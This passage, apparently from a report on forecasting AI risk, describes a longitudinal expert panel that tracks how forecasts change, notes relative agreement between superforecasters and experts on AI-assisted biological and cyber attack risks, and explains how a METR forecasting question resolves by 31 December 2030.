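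The institute now questions a larger group of experts repeatedly to see who updates their forecasts and when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute published the fifth round in February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The project should provide better evidence about how forecasts change, but its participants are not the people on the earlier panel. Forecasters may also disagree less about some nearer dangers. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and experts had so far been relatively close on the risks of AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks.

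The METR question resolves "yes" as soon as an evaluator reports all three abilities, and otherwise resolves "no" on 31 December 2030. A "yes" would push people like Yael and Blake further apart. A "no" was expected to bring them slightly closer, but it can't come before the deadline.
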